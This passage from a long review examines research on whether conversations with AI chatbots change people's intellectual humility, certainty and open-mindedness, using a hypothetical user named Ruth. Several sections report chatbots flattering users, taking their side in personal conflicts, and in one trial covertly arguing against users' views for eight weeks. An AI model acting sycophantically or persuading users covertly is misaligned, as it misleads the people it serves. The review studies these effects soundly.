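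The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers this the best-supported way of increasing humility. Both groups wrote every day, so the difference can't be due to keeping a diary, and the researchers didn't rely on people's ratings of themselves. The benefit may not extend beyond personal experience, which is what the diaries were about. Ruth could learn to see her brother's side of a quarrel without becoming any fairer to the packaging industry. People also wrote their final accounts at the end of the month of practice, so the accounts don't show what happened once people stopped.

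Self-distancing doesn't always work. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Interventions to Promote Intellectual Humility*, a study from Wake Forest University, assigned students to self-distancing, one of two other writing exercises or a control condition. The groups did not differ significantly in humility, tolerance, wisdom or well-being. A weak exercise or a small sample could explain the null result, so it doesn't refute the diary study, but it is a reason not to assume that every distanced writing exercise will help.

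### Courses, camps and training

Teachers have more time than experimenters, but they can seldom assign students at random. In one study, some undergraduates began a five-week philosophy course with a lesson on intellectual humility, and others took the course without it. By the end, students who had the lesson were more inclined to seek compromise in conflicts and their classmates saw them as humbler, but their ratings of their own humility had not increased. They may have become more pleasant in disagreements without becoming humbler, or the lesson may have led them to judge themselves by a stricter standard, which is a form of response shift.

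Another study looked at a week-long philosophy summer camp for school students. Students who had attended for at least three years rated themselves somewhat humbler than those who had attended once or twice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since teenagers who enjoy having their views questioned are probably more likely to return.

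The best evidence that teaching can change these traits comes from randomized trials of *Perspectives*, an online programme that teaches people to listen actively and manage conflict across political divides. Welker and colleagues (2023) found small-to-medium increases in humility. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these trials promising but says researchers need to repeat such work before they can be confident about any method.

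Ordinary teaching may also have an effect. In a study of middle schools, students expressed more humility over time when their teachers emphasised mastering the material. Nobody was trying to make these students humble, so this is more like everyday conversation than a course meant to teach humility. However, these teachers may also differ in other ways, such as having calmer classes.

There is less evidence on AOT. Scores rose after Erceg and colleagues' computer game and online module, but the participants may only have learned which answers score best.

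### What could ordinary conversation do?

Ruth isn't in therapy, taking a course or trying to become humbler, so the gains of 0.37 from months of treatment and about 0.5 from working on a chosen trait are closer to upper limits than to forecasts for her, especially as openness was the exception among the traits that changed. The smallest gains, 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, followed the quizzes, and the quizzes may not have caused all of that.

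It seems reasonable to expect months of ordinary conversation with someone who sometimes disagrees to produce a lasting average gain of 0 to 0.2 standard deviations in general humility or AOT. This range is a judgement based on related studies, none of which measured the effect directly. A gain of 0.1 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a gain of 0.2 would move them to about the 58th. Humility about a single issue could change much more right after people discuss it, but there is little reason to expect most of that change to last or to spread to other issues.

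The range could be too low, because someone who talks to an assistant every day for six months has far more conversation than Thorson's participants had in four meetings. The scales may also miss real change. The philosophy students' classmates noticed a difference that the students' own ratings didn't show, and in the trial on a simulated Reddit, people's posts became humbler while their questionnaire scores stayed the same. But classmates and people coding text mostly see manners and phrasing, which are easier to change than the way someone handles evidence.

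Hardly anyone designs programmes to reduce open-mindedness, so it is harder to estimate how far it could fall. Some evidence suggests that people's surroundings can reduce it. People whose social networks share one ideology become more resistant over time to changing their ideological beliefs than people in mixed networks. In one experiment, people who felt highly threatened became less comfortable considering opposing political opinions than people who felt moderately threatened. A companion that always agreed with Ruth might resemble the uniform network, and one that attacked her views might resemble the threat. With either companion, her open-mindedness could plausibly fall, and these studies give no good reason to think that a fall would be smaller than a gain.

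## What does one conversation with an AI change?

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to a single conversation with an agreeable or challenging AI companion. Most measured people's opinions about one issue, or how sure people were of those opinions. Ruth could become less certain about plastics and stay just as stubborn about rent control, so we can't learn much about her disposition from results like these. Fewer teams have measured general humility. In D'Alonzo and colleagues' trial on a simulated Reddit, AI prompts changed how people wrote but not their humility scores. Mahjabin and Baten had more success with an AI that taught people about humility directly.

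### A 12-minute lesson

Mahjabin and Baten recruited 400 American adults online and randomly assigned half of them to a dialogue with GPT-4.1 about intellectual humility. The dialogue had three stages of about four minutes each. Participants first explained humility in their own words, then applied it to some scenarios and analysed their own responses, and finally thought of situations in which humility would help or a lack of it would cause trouble. The researchers instructed the bot to be friendly and accepting, to keep its replies to 20–40 words, and to ask one open question each time. The other half spent the same time chatting about healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

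Everyone answered Leary's six humility items on a seven-point scale before the chat, right after it and 14 days later.

| Average change since the start | Right after | 14 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Humility dialogue | +0.260 | +0.142 |
| Unrelated chat | +0.073 | −0.045 |
| Difference | 0.187 | 0.187 |

A difference of 0.187 is about what we would see if each person in the humility group had raised one of their six answers by one extra step. The average answer at the start was 5.9, where 6 means "agree" and 7 means "strongly agree", so many of these steps were probably from "agree" to "strongly agree".

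The humility group lost almost half of its gain within two weeks, but the other group's average fell by the same amount. Something other than the lesson probably lowered both, such as people answering more generously at the end of a session than on an ordinary day. The difference between the groups is therefore the right measure of the lesson's effect, and it didn't shrink. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the effect runs from −0.09 to +0.09, though, so up to about half of the effect could have faded. Attrition is unlikely to explain the result, because 174 people in the humility group and 172 in the other completed all three questionnaires.

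The published effect size of 0.46, which Mahjabin and Baten call moderate, is based on the standard deviation of people's gains, which was 0.45 in the humility group, 0.34 in the other, and about 0.40 for the two combined. Measured against the standard deviation of the starting scores (0.763), the effect is only about 0.25. The 0.46 is larger because people who start with high scores tend to stay high, so gains vary much less than scores do. It would be larger still if people answered the scale more consistently, even if the average gain stayed the same. The 0.25 measures how far the average person moved relative to other people, which was from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. It is larger than the effects of 0.07 to 0.14 that followed the short quizzes, and slightly larger than the 0 to 0.2 that seemed reasonable to expect from months of ordinary conversation.

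### Who improved?

A small average gain could come from everyone changing a little or from a few people changing a lot. To find out which happened, Mahjabin and Baten calculated a *reliable change index* for each participant by dividing the person's change in score by the amount of noise expected in that change, 0.398 points. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline. If nobody had really changed, noise would still put about 2.5% of people in each category.

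Suppose Ruth's six answers add up to 35, an average of 5.83. If she raises four of them by one step, her average goes up by 0.67 and her index is 1.68, which could easily be noise. If she raises five, her index is 2.09 and she counts as improved.

In the humility group, 14.5% of people (29 of 200) improved reliably, compared with 4.5% (9 of 200) in the other group, so the lesson led to a reliable improvement in about one extra person in ten. Reliable declines were rare, at 1.0% in the humility group and 2.5% in the other. The lesson might also have helped some people whose improvement couldn't be detected. A reliable improvement required a gain of five points, which was impossible for anyone who scored at least 38 out of 42 at the start, probably about a third of the participants.

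People's gains also varied more in the humility group, and their scores before and after the chat correlated at 0.80 rather than 0.90. The lesson seems to have affected some people much more than others. Mahjabin and Baten found no sign that its effect depended on political party or on any of the Big Five traits, so we don't know what kind of person it affected most.

### Humility or the right answers?

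The index can show that a change was too large to be noise, but not what caused it. A participant who had become humbler and one who had learned which answers sounded humble would get the same result. Participants may well have learned which answers sounded humble, since the bot's instructions listed three lessons that closely match the six items on the scale.

| Lesson | Items on the scale (paraphrased) |
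|---|---|
| Be aware of the limits of your knowledge | I question my opinions because they could be wrong. I accept that my beliefs may be mistaken. |
| Be open to opposing viewpoints | I see value in opinions that differ from mine. I am open to information that contradicts what I think. |
| Be willing to revise beliefs when the evidence is strong | I reconsider my opinions when I get new evidence. I am open to changing them when evidence conflicts. |

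Participants spent 12 minutes explaining these ideas, applying them and thinking of reasons they were good. They then said how well the same ideas described them. The control group's chat never mentioned humility, so comparing the groups can't show whether participants became humbler or only learned what the researchers valued. The retest two weeks later doesn't resolve this, because people can easily remember for that long that reconsidering one's opinions is good.

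Some overlap between a lesson and a test is normal, as with driving lessons and the driving test. But a driving examiner watches the person drive, whereas here the participants graded themselves.

Mahjabin and Baten defend their use of a questionnaire partly by pointing out problems with the alternatives. Someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble or just dislike conflict, and someone who looks for more information may be humble, curious or anxious. What people do also depends on the topic, the stakes and who is watching. These difficulties affect most of the behavioural tasks that researchers have tried so far.

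Their other arguments are weaker. They cite evidence that humility scores have little to do with the wish to look good and are linked to behaviour such as seeking information. But that evidence comes from people who hadn't just been taught which answers are admirable, and such a lesson could raise the scores without changing the behaviour. They also see the uneven gains as a sign that the dialogue engaged some people's thinking more than others'. But the gains would also be uneven if some participants had paid more attention to the lesson.

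The null result from the simulated Reddit trial makes coaching look more likely. Participants practised writing humbly and an AI corrected them, but they had no lesson that resembled the questionnaire, and their scores didn't change. This is only weak evidence, because the two trials differ in many other ways, including the scale.

Mahjabin and Baten conclude only that an experiment can shift general humility as measured by questionnaires. They say they don't know which part of the dialogue mattered, or whether the gains would carry over from a friendly chat to an argument with more at stake. The trial is still the best evidence that one conversation with an AI can change how people answer questions about their views in general, and that the change can last two weeks. But it tested a lesson that researchers had designed to promote humility, and people seldom ask for such a lesson when they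 argue with an assistant about a topic such as plastics.

### An opponent who listens

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, studied a conversation closer to an ordinary argument. In two experiments in early 2025, a total of 1,035 Americans gave their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Most then discussed their most extreme position with GPT-4o-mini, which argued against it. These participants knew they were talking to an AI and had to send it at least six messages.

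Some participants got a blunt AI opponent, and others got a receptive one that hedged its claims, acknowledged what the person had said and avoided flat contradiction. A third version was receptive and also showed "active listening", mainly by ending each message with a question. A control group talked to a friendly bot about firefighters, a topic borrowed from an experiment in which conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

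Both the blunt bot and the listening bot made people's positions less extreme than the firefighter chat did, with a *d* of 0.28 for the blunt bot and 0.27 for the listening bot, based on the spread of people's changes. The control group was essential because Hruschka and Appel picked each person's most extreme answer out of four, and an unusually extreme answer tends to be followed by a milder one even if nothing happens in between. In the first experiment alone, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

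These results are changes of opinion. Hruschka and Appel measured humility with an adapted version of Hoyle's topic-specific scale, which has statements about being open to information that might change one's view on the issue. Participants scored higher on humility after talking to the listening bot (*d* = 0.26 across the two experiments, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42).

It's unclear which group this figure compares the listening bot with. The results section doesn't name one, but the abstract contrasts high receptiveness with low, which suggests it's the blunt bot. This matters because a blunt opponent might make people defensive, which would make the listening bot look good by comparison. We can't learn much about this from the first experiment, because it measured humility only after the chat.

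The second experiment also measured humility beforehand, so we can roughly estimate how much it changed in each group. Across everyone, humility rose by an average of 0.20 points. Compared with the average of the three groups, the change was 0.14 points higher with the listening bot, 0.11 lower with the blunt one, and therefore about 0.03 lower with the firefighter chat.

| Second experiment | Approximate change in humility (seven-point scale) |
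|---|---|
| Listening bot | +0.34 |
| Firefighter chat | +0.17 |
| Blunt bot | +0.09 |

The listening bot therefore raised humility by about 0.25 points more than the blunt bot, but by only about 0.17 points more than a chat about firefighters. These differences are 0.15 and 0.10 standard deviations of the starting scores (SD = 1.64). The blunt bot also raised people's humility, but by less.

The two bots moved opinions equally far but had different effects on humility, so how far a single conversation moves someone's opinion doesn't determine how it affects their humility. This result also helps address a known weakness of Hoyle's scale, that people with moderate opinions score higher on it. If the listening bot had raised humility scores just by making people more moderate, the blunt bot should have raised them as much.

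People who scored as humbler at the start were no more affected by the counterarguments than anyone else. The scale may still be valid, because a humble person doesn't have to accept every argument, and the experiments didn't test whether people responded more to strong arguments than to weak ones.

### Does the manner carry over?

Hruschka and Appel also used software to measure how receptive participants' language was. People who talked to the listening bot wrote more receptively than people who talked to the blunt one (*d* = 0.61) or who chatted about firefighters (*d* = 0.49). In the second experiment, participants then replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, and the groups no longer differed in how receptively they wrote.

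This is one of the few direct tests of whether a habit carries over from one conversation to others, and it is evidence against a change in disposition. People seem to have matched the tone of whoever they were talking to. But the test changed both the conversation partner and the topic, so it doesn't show which mattered. Ruth might have stayed receptive with her brother if they had also discussed plastics, or with the bot if it had moved on to rent control.

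Some effects did extend to other people. Compared with participants who had talked to the blunt bot, those who had talked to the listening bot said they were more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them about the same issue (*d* = 0.29), but nobody checked whether they went on to do so. They also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them about the issue than either of the other groups did.

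### When the AI agrees

Most assistants aren't designed to argue with their users, and some flatter them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 3,285 people. The details here come from *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion about gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed one group's views, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

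*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. Disagreeable chatbots lowered extremity by 2.28 points and also lowered certainty. If Ruth had been 80% certain of her view, a sycophantic chat might have made her about 84% certain.

The third experiment tested separately the effects of praising the user and supplying convenient facts, both of which sycophantic chatbots do. Some of the chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only validated the user or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up more extreme after agreement than after disagreement. When they gave none, whether the chatbot validated or disagreed made no difference to how extreme people ended up. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the chat.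 The effect of facts fits Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery experiment, in which selective examples made people surer of wrong guesses.

The extra certainty isn't justified, because it comes from hearing one side. The drop in certainty after a disagreeable chat isn't necessarily an improvement, because a chatbot that gives only the other side's facts is also one-sided, and someone whose view was well supported would have been right to stay as certain as before. We can't tell from either result whether people became better or worse at weighing evidence.

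Two other findings come closer to open-mindedness. The first is that people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. These ratings reflect people's general view of themselves rather than their opinion on a single issue such as guns, and someone who thinks more highly of their own intelligence may see less reason to check their conclusions. But the conversation was brief, and the effect could wear off by the next day.

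People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they preferred the sycophantic ones when given a choice. An actively open-minded person would be at least as suspicious of an adviser who always agreed as of a disagreeable one. The preference also limits what a challenging assistant could achieve outside an experiment, where people can switch to another chatbot.

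### Who was right in the quarrel?

An AI's agreement has a larger effect when people ask about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The AI either took their side or told them they had behaved badly.

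Participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got the sycophantic AI and those who got the critical one.

| | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
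| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person in the conflict, where 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. This analysis was exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to behaviour than most outcomes measured in this field.

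These effects look much bigger than those in the political experiments. In the live chats, the gap in how right people felt was 17% of the rating scale's range, while the extremity of people's political opinions differed by only about 5 percentage points between sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots. The comparison is rough because the measures differ. A plausible explanation is that people have heard many arguments about gun control and have often settled on a view, whereas the AI may be the first outsider to comment on a recent quarrel, and it gets only one side of the story.

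Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral group, because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of each difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. If Ruth was one point more convinced after a sycophantic chat than she would have been after a critical one, the flattery might have raised her rating by a point, or the criticism might have lowered it by a point.

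Feeling less in the right is an improvement only if the person was in the wrong. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is some evidence that they were. Nobody judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Making the AI warmer or more machine-like didn't significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Neither did telling people that a human had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed human more. The sycophantic replies may have had their effect because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Similarly, in the political experiments, an AI seems to have influenced people mainly through what it left out.

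Willingness to admit a mistake is part of open-mindedness, so these results are more relevant than a shift of opinion about guns. But they concern only one mistake, minutes after one conversation. Ruth might refuse to apologise to her brother and still be as willing as ever to admit other errors the next day. A more lasting change might require repeated conversations. These are plausible, because participants in the first and third experiments were about 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic AI than to the critical one. Ibrahim and colleagues have followed people through several weeks of such conversations.

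### What about an ordinary assistant?

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI how to behave. The effect of an assistant without such instructions is less clear. In Rathje and colleagues' research, the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which the researchers hadn't expected. But Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary models often take the user's side. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On forum posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The sycophantic AI in their live chats affirmed people about as often as leading commercial systems did. An ordinary assistant might therefore be close to neutral on gun control but still flatter users about their personal conflicts.

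The effect of an assistant also depends on what people would have done without it. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini with an ordinary search engine. They randomly assigned 194 people to research one of four debated topics with one of these tools. One topic, whether to ban bottled water, was close to Ruth's. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after the research, and explained their own position.

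| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Critical reasoning (0–4) | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Certainty (1–5) | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| Kept the same opinion | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Switched sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Time spent | 479 seconds | 329 seconds |

The researchers found no significant difference in new arguments or critical reasoning, though they had expected the chatbot to do worse. Certainty and changes of opinion were also similar. Chatbot users spent almost 50% longer on the task, perhaps because they had long replies to read, but did not learn more.

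The critical reasoning score is the most relevant of these outcomes because half of it depended on whether people mentioned more than one perspective when explaining their position. That measures how they reason rather than what they believe. But they gave these explanations right after researching the same topic, so the score reflects how they were reasoning at that moment, not a lasting disposition.

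The result suggests that a single session with a chatbot does no great harm compared with searching, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Yu and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, twice the effect of the humility lesson. They had no group that used neither tool, so both tools could have improved or worsened people's reasoning by the same amount. The topics were old and familiar, and most participants lived in South Africa and had university degrees, so the result might not hold for other topics or people.

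Yu and colleagues measured humility with Leary's scale, but only at the end and only as a fixed trait that might influence learning. Among chatbot users, those with low humility listed more new arguments and reasoned better than those with high humility, while search users showed no such pattern. The groups in this comparison were small and the researchers present it as exploratory, so the result may well be due to chance. Because they had assigned the tools at random, they could also have compared the average humility of chatbot users and search users to test whether researching a topic for a few minutes with a chatbot leaves people more or less humble than doing so with a search engine.

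## What happens when people talk to an AI for weeks?

To distinguish a lasting change in disposition from a momentary state, researchers have to repeat the conversations over weeks and then check what changes remain. Several teams did some version of this in 2026, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most informative trial on humility.

### Twelve conversations about personal problems

In the fourth of their five experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of American adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned 1,364 of them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. People in the three AI groups had four conversations a week for three weeks. Each time, they chose one of 16 personal topics, such as relationships, career decisions or habits, and exchanged seven to 20 turns with the assistant. People in the no-AI group completed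 only the first and last surveys.

All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had instructions to agree with users and support them. GPT-4o tends to agree with people even without instructions, so the neutral assistant had a second step that removed any validating language left in its replies. For the challenging one, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which the user asked the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

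Humility was one of the trial's four primary outcomes, and it could plausibly have risen or fallen. Feeling understood by another person seems to make people humbler, and participants felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the other two. But weeks of validation could also have inflated their view of themselves.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
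| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | 0.719 |

Humility was almost identical in the two groups. The clearest difference in the table was in social satisfaction, which averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic assistant and 5.70 with the neutral one. People in the sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to their assistant as to friends and family. These differences could eventually affect open-mindedness. If Ruth enjoyed talking to her brother less and took her problems to the assistant instead, she would hear fewer of his objections. So far this is only a possibility, because participants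 spent as much time with other people as before.

A single sycophantic chat can make people surer of a political opinion, but over 12 chats, participants' certainty stayed level or fell slightly from session to session. People with the sycophantic assistant were more certain than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

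The main paper gives no confidence interval for the humility result, but we can estimate one. Four equal groups would have about 341 people each. If we ignore people's starting scores, the margin of error on *d* is

1.96 × √(2 ÷ 341) ≈ 0.15.

Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, which removes some of the noise. If scores at the start and end correlate at *r*, the adjustment multiplies the margin by √(1 − *r*²). With *r* = 0.7, a little below the one-month correlation for the Comprehensive scale, the margin falls to about 0.11. About 16% of people in the AI groups didn't finish all 12 sessions. An estimate based only on those who did would have a larger margin, 0.12 with the adjustment and 0.16 without it.

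By this rough calculation, the trial rules out differences in humility of more than about 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. A difference of 0.15 is the gap between the 50th and 56th percentiles. The trial therefore excludes an effect as large as the 0.25 that followed the 12-minute lesson on humility, but not one as small as the 0.07 to 0.14 that followed the short quizzes. Most of the range that seemed plausible for months of ordinary conversation, 0 to 0.2, remains possible.

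The calculation also applies only to the difference between two assistants. If three weeks of talking about their problems had made the sycophantic and neutral groups humbler by the same amount, *d* would still be close to zero. Comparing them with the no-AI group would reveal this shared change, and comparing them with the challenging group would show whether being questioned helps. The main paper reports neither comparison for humility. It also leaves the details of its scales to a supplement, although the choice of humility scale can change a study's conclusion.

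### How Ruth's conversations would differ

Ruth would talk to her assistant far more than these participants did, since four evenings a week for six months is about 100 conversations. Suppose every 12 conversations lowered her humility by 0.02 standard deviations, an effect far too small for the trial to detect. If these effects added up, she would lose about 0.17 standard deviations over the six months. But they might not add up, because humility could follow either of two patterns seen in the trial. People's greater willingness to seek advice from the sycophantic assistant appeared early and then persisted, whereas their sense that it understood them kept growing for three weeks.

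Ruth's assistant might also remember what she told it in earlier conversations. Many commercial assistants now do this, although the trial's assistants started afresh each time. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of personalisation may increase sycophancy. But memory could also help, because an assistant that remembered what Ruth said in March could point out in June that she was contradicting herself.

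The topics also differed. Someone deciding whether to leave a job has less reason to defend a position than someone arguing about a plastics ban. But an analysis of real conversations cited in the paper found sycophancy most often in relationship advice, so the trial did cover a topic where harm was likely.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested how one conversation about a conflict affected people's view of the other person involved. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant didn't blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than people who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues found much larger effects when they compared flattery with criticism. Some of that difference may have come from the criticism, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

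The trial measured humility with a survey, so it can't show how participants would have handled an argument against their beliefs. Their behaviour could have changed even though their scores didn't, as on the simulated Reddit.

Finally, Ruth can choose her assistant. In the fifth experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while people who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

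### Arguing against one's own side

Political argument is closer to what Ruth does. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, studied 527 American Republicans and Democrats, most of whom argued with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Some were assigned to defend their own view against the chatbot, and others to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. A small comparison group wrote essays alone. Two weeks later, 350 participants returned and did the same task on a different issue. The researchers had told participants that the purpose was to collect opinions for training AI, which made it hard to guess what answers the researchers wanted.

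The outcome closest to open-mindedness was trait empathy, which here means a general tendency to see things from other people's point of view. It is more like respecting others' views than treating evidence fairly. The table shows how it changed among people who talked to the chatbot.

| Period | Defended their own view | Argued against their own view |
|---|---|---|
| First session | Rose (0.21) | No significant change |
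| Two weeks between sessions | No significant change | Rose (0.17) |
| Second session | No significant change | No significant change |
| Start to finish | No significant change | No significant change |

The figures in brackets are in standard deviations of people's changes, not of their scores.

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues suggest that the delayed rise among people who argued against their own opinions could be a *sleeper effect*, in which a message has more influence later than it does at first. Participants may have forgotten the chatbot's fluent defence of their real opinion sooner than they forgot the arguments they had worked out for the other side. If so, a survey straight after the conversation would miss the benefit.

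But this result is weak evidence. It comes from an exploratory analysis that wasn't preregistered. The table contains eight tests, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be about 34%. The tests overlap, so that figure is only a guide, but a *p*-value of 0.029 isn't impressive among eight tests. Only ten essay writers provided the comparison over the two-week gap. A third of all participants dropped out between the sessions, and women and Republicans were more likely to leave.

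One problem probably worked in the opposite direction. About 17% of the people told to argue against their own view didn't do it. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues compared everyone by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the instruction, which is called an *intention-to-treat* analysis. This avoids comparing only the people who were willing to play devil's advocate, who may have been more open-minded to begin with, but it also tends to make a real effect look smaller.

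The immediate results are more reliable. People who defended their own view to a chatbot that argued against it moved further towards the other side than people who defended theirs in an essay (*d* = 0.43). Their opinions on three other issues, which nobody had discussed, didn't change. We would expect this if the chatbot had persuaded them about one issue, but it doesn't show that their open-mindedness stayed the same. If Ruth became more open-minded while discussing plastics, she would still have no reason to change her mind about rent control until she heard a good argument about it.

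People who argued against their own view with the chatbot reported less understanding of the other side just afterwards than people who did so in an essay (*d* = 0.53). Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues think that hearing a knowledgeable chatbot support the participants' real opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it. The difference was smaller when the chatbot was collaborative than when it was trying to win. An assistant that defends the user's existing view too well could therefore make the exercise less useful.

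### Three months of feedback on essays

*Using AI-Generated Feedback to Improve Critical Thinking and Writing Proficiency* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. In the study, 260 Chinese sixth-graders, aged 11 to 13, wrote seven essays over three months. An AI tool built on the DeepSeek model read each handwritten essay and returned comments, such as a suggestion to add a counterargument, within 40 seconds on average. The students then revised their work before a teacher reviewed it.

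The students also completed a questionnaire adapted from the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory, which has a separate score for open-mindedness. That score didn't change significantly, and neither did the total (*d* = 0.05). Three of the other six scores did change. Dividing the published *t* statistics by the square root of 260 gives the size of each change, again in standard deviations of people's changes:

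| Score | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | +0.32 | < 0.001 |
| Confidence in one's critical thinking | +0.19 | 0.003 |
| Cognitive maturity | −0.15 | 0.019 |

The researchers link the rise in truth-seeking to finding evidence and arguing in depth, which is close to the "search" half of AOT. The first two changes are unlikely to be chance results of testing seven scores, but the third could be.

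However, the study had no control group because the school's curriculum left no room for one. Children of this age mature quickly, their teachers were also teaching them to write, and the students had seen the questionnaire before. Any of these could have raised truth-seeking without the AI. The flat open-mindedness score is just as hard to interpret, because it might have fallen if the students hadn't used the tool.

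Zhu, Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower maturity scores to students realizing that problems were more complicated than they had thought and correcting an inflated view of themselves. This could be true, and would be an example of response shift. But they interpret higher scores as improvement and a lower score as better self-knowledge, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the tool. To test their explanation, they would have needed a measure other than self-ratings, such as independent readers' judgments of whether the later essays were fairer to opposing views.

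### Eight weeks of covert argument

The trials described so far gave people set tasks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead let 3,160 people use a chatbot over eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

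| | Shift in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

One conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of use, most likely because economic policy seldom came up during those weeks. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, more than three-quarters of use was for practical guidance, finding information or writing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of AI, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

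These are changes of opinion, so they are poor evidence of how open-minded people are. If Ruth still supported the plastics ban after eight weeks of covert argument, she might have dismissed the arguments, weighed them and found them weak, or only asked about unrelated things such as recipes. The 21-point shift is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect fair-mindedness or gullibility.

The trial suggests that studies of open-mindedness that require people to debate an assistant several times a week may find an effect that hardly occurs in ordinary use, where most conversations contain nothing to disagree about. Ruth argues about politics several evenings a week, which is unusual, so a result that applied to her might not apply to most users.

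Conversations with AI can have lasting effects on opinion or certainty without continuing for weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that the AI could strengthen their views. This conflicts with the finding that sycophantic chatbots increase certainty, and it shows how much such results can depend on study design.

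In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people talk to a chatbot about acts such as a manager promoting a less able relative. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act as very wrong and for strictness if they had rated it as only slightly wrong. Participants' judgements moved in the intended direction and had not moved back 14 to 16 days later.

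Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled out the possibility that ratings moved towards the middle without the chatbot's influence. Extreme ratings tend to become milder anyway, and the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle. The average rating in the control condition hardly moved, but high and low ratings could have drifted towards the middle and cancelled each other out. People's views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently than their views on how wrong the acts were. A change in how wrong people think an act is, without a reliable change in how much punishment they think it deserves, is weak evidence of a new way of thinking.

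### When the assistant is no longer there

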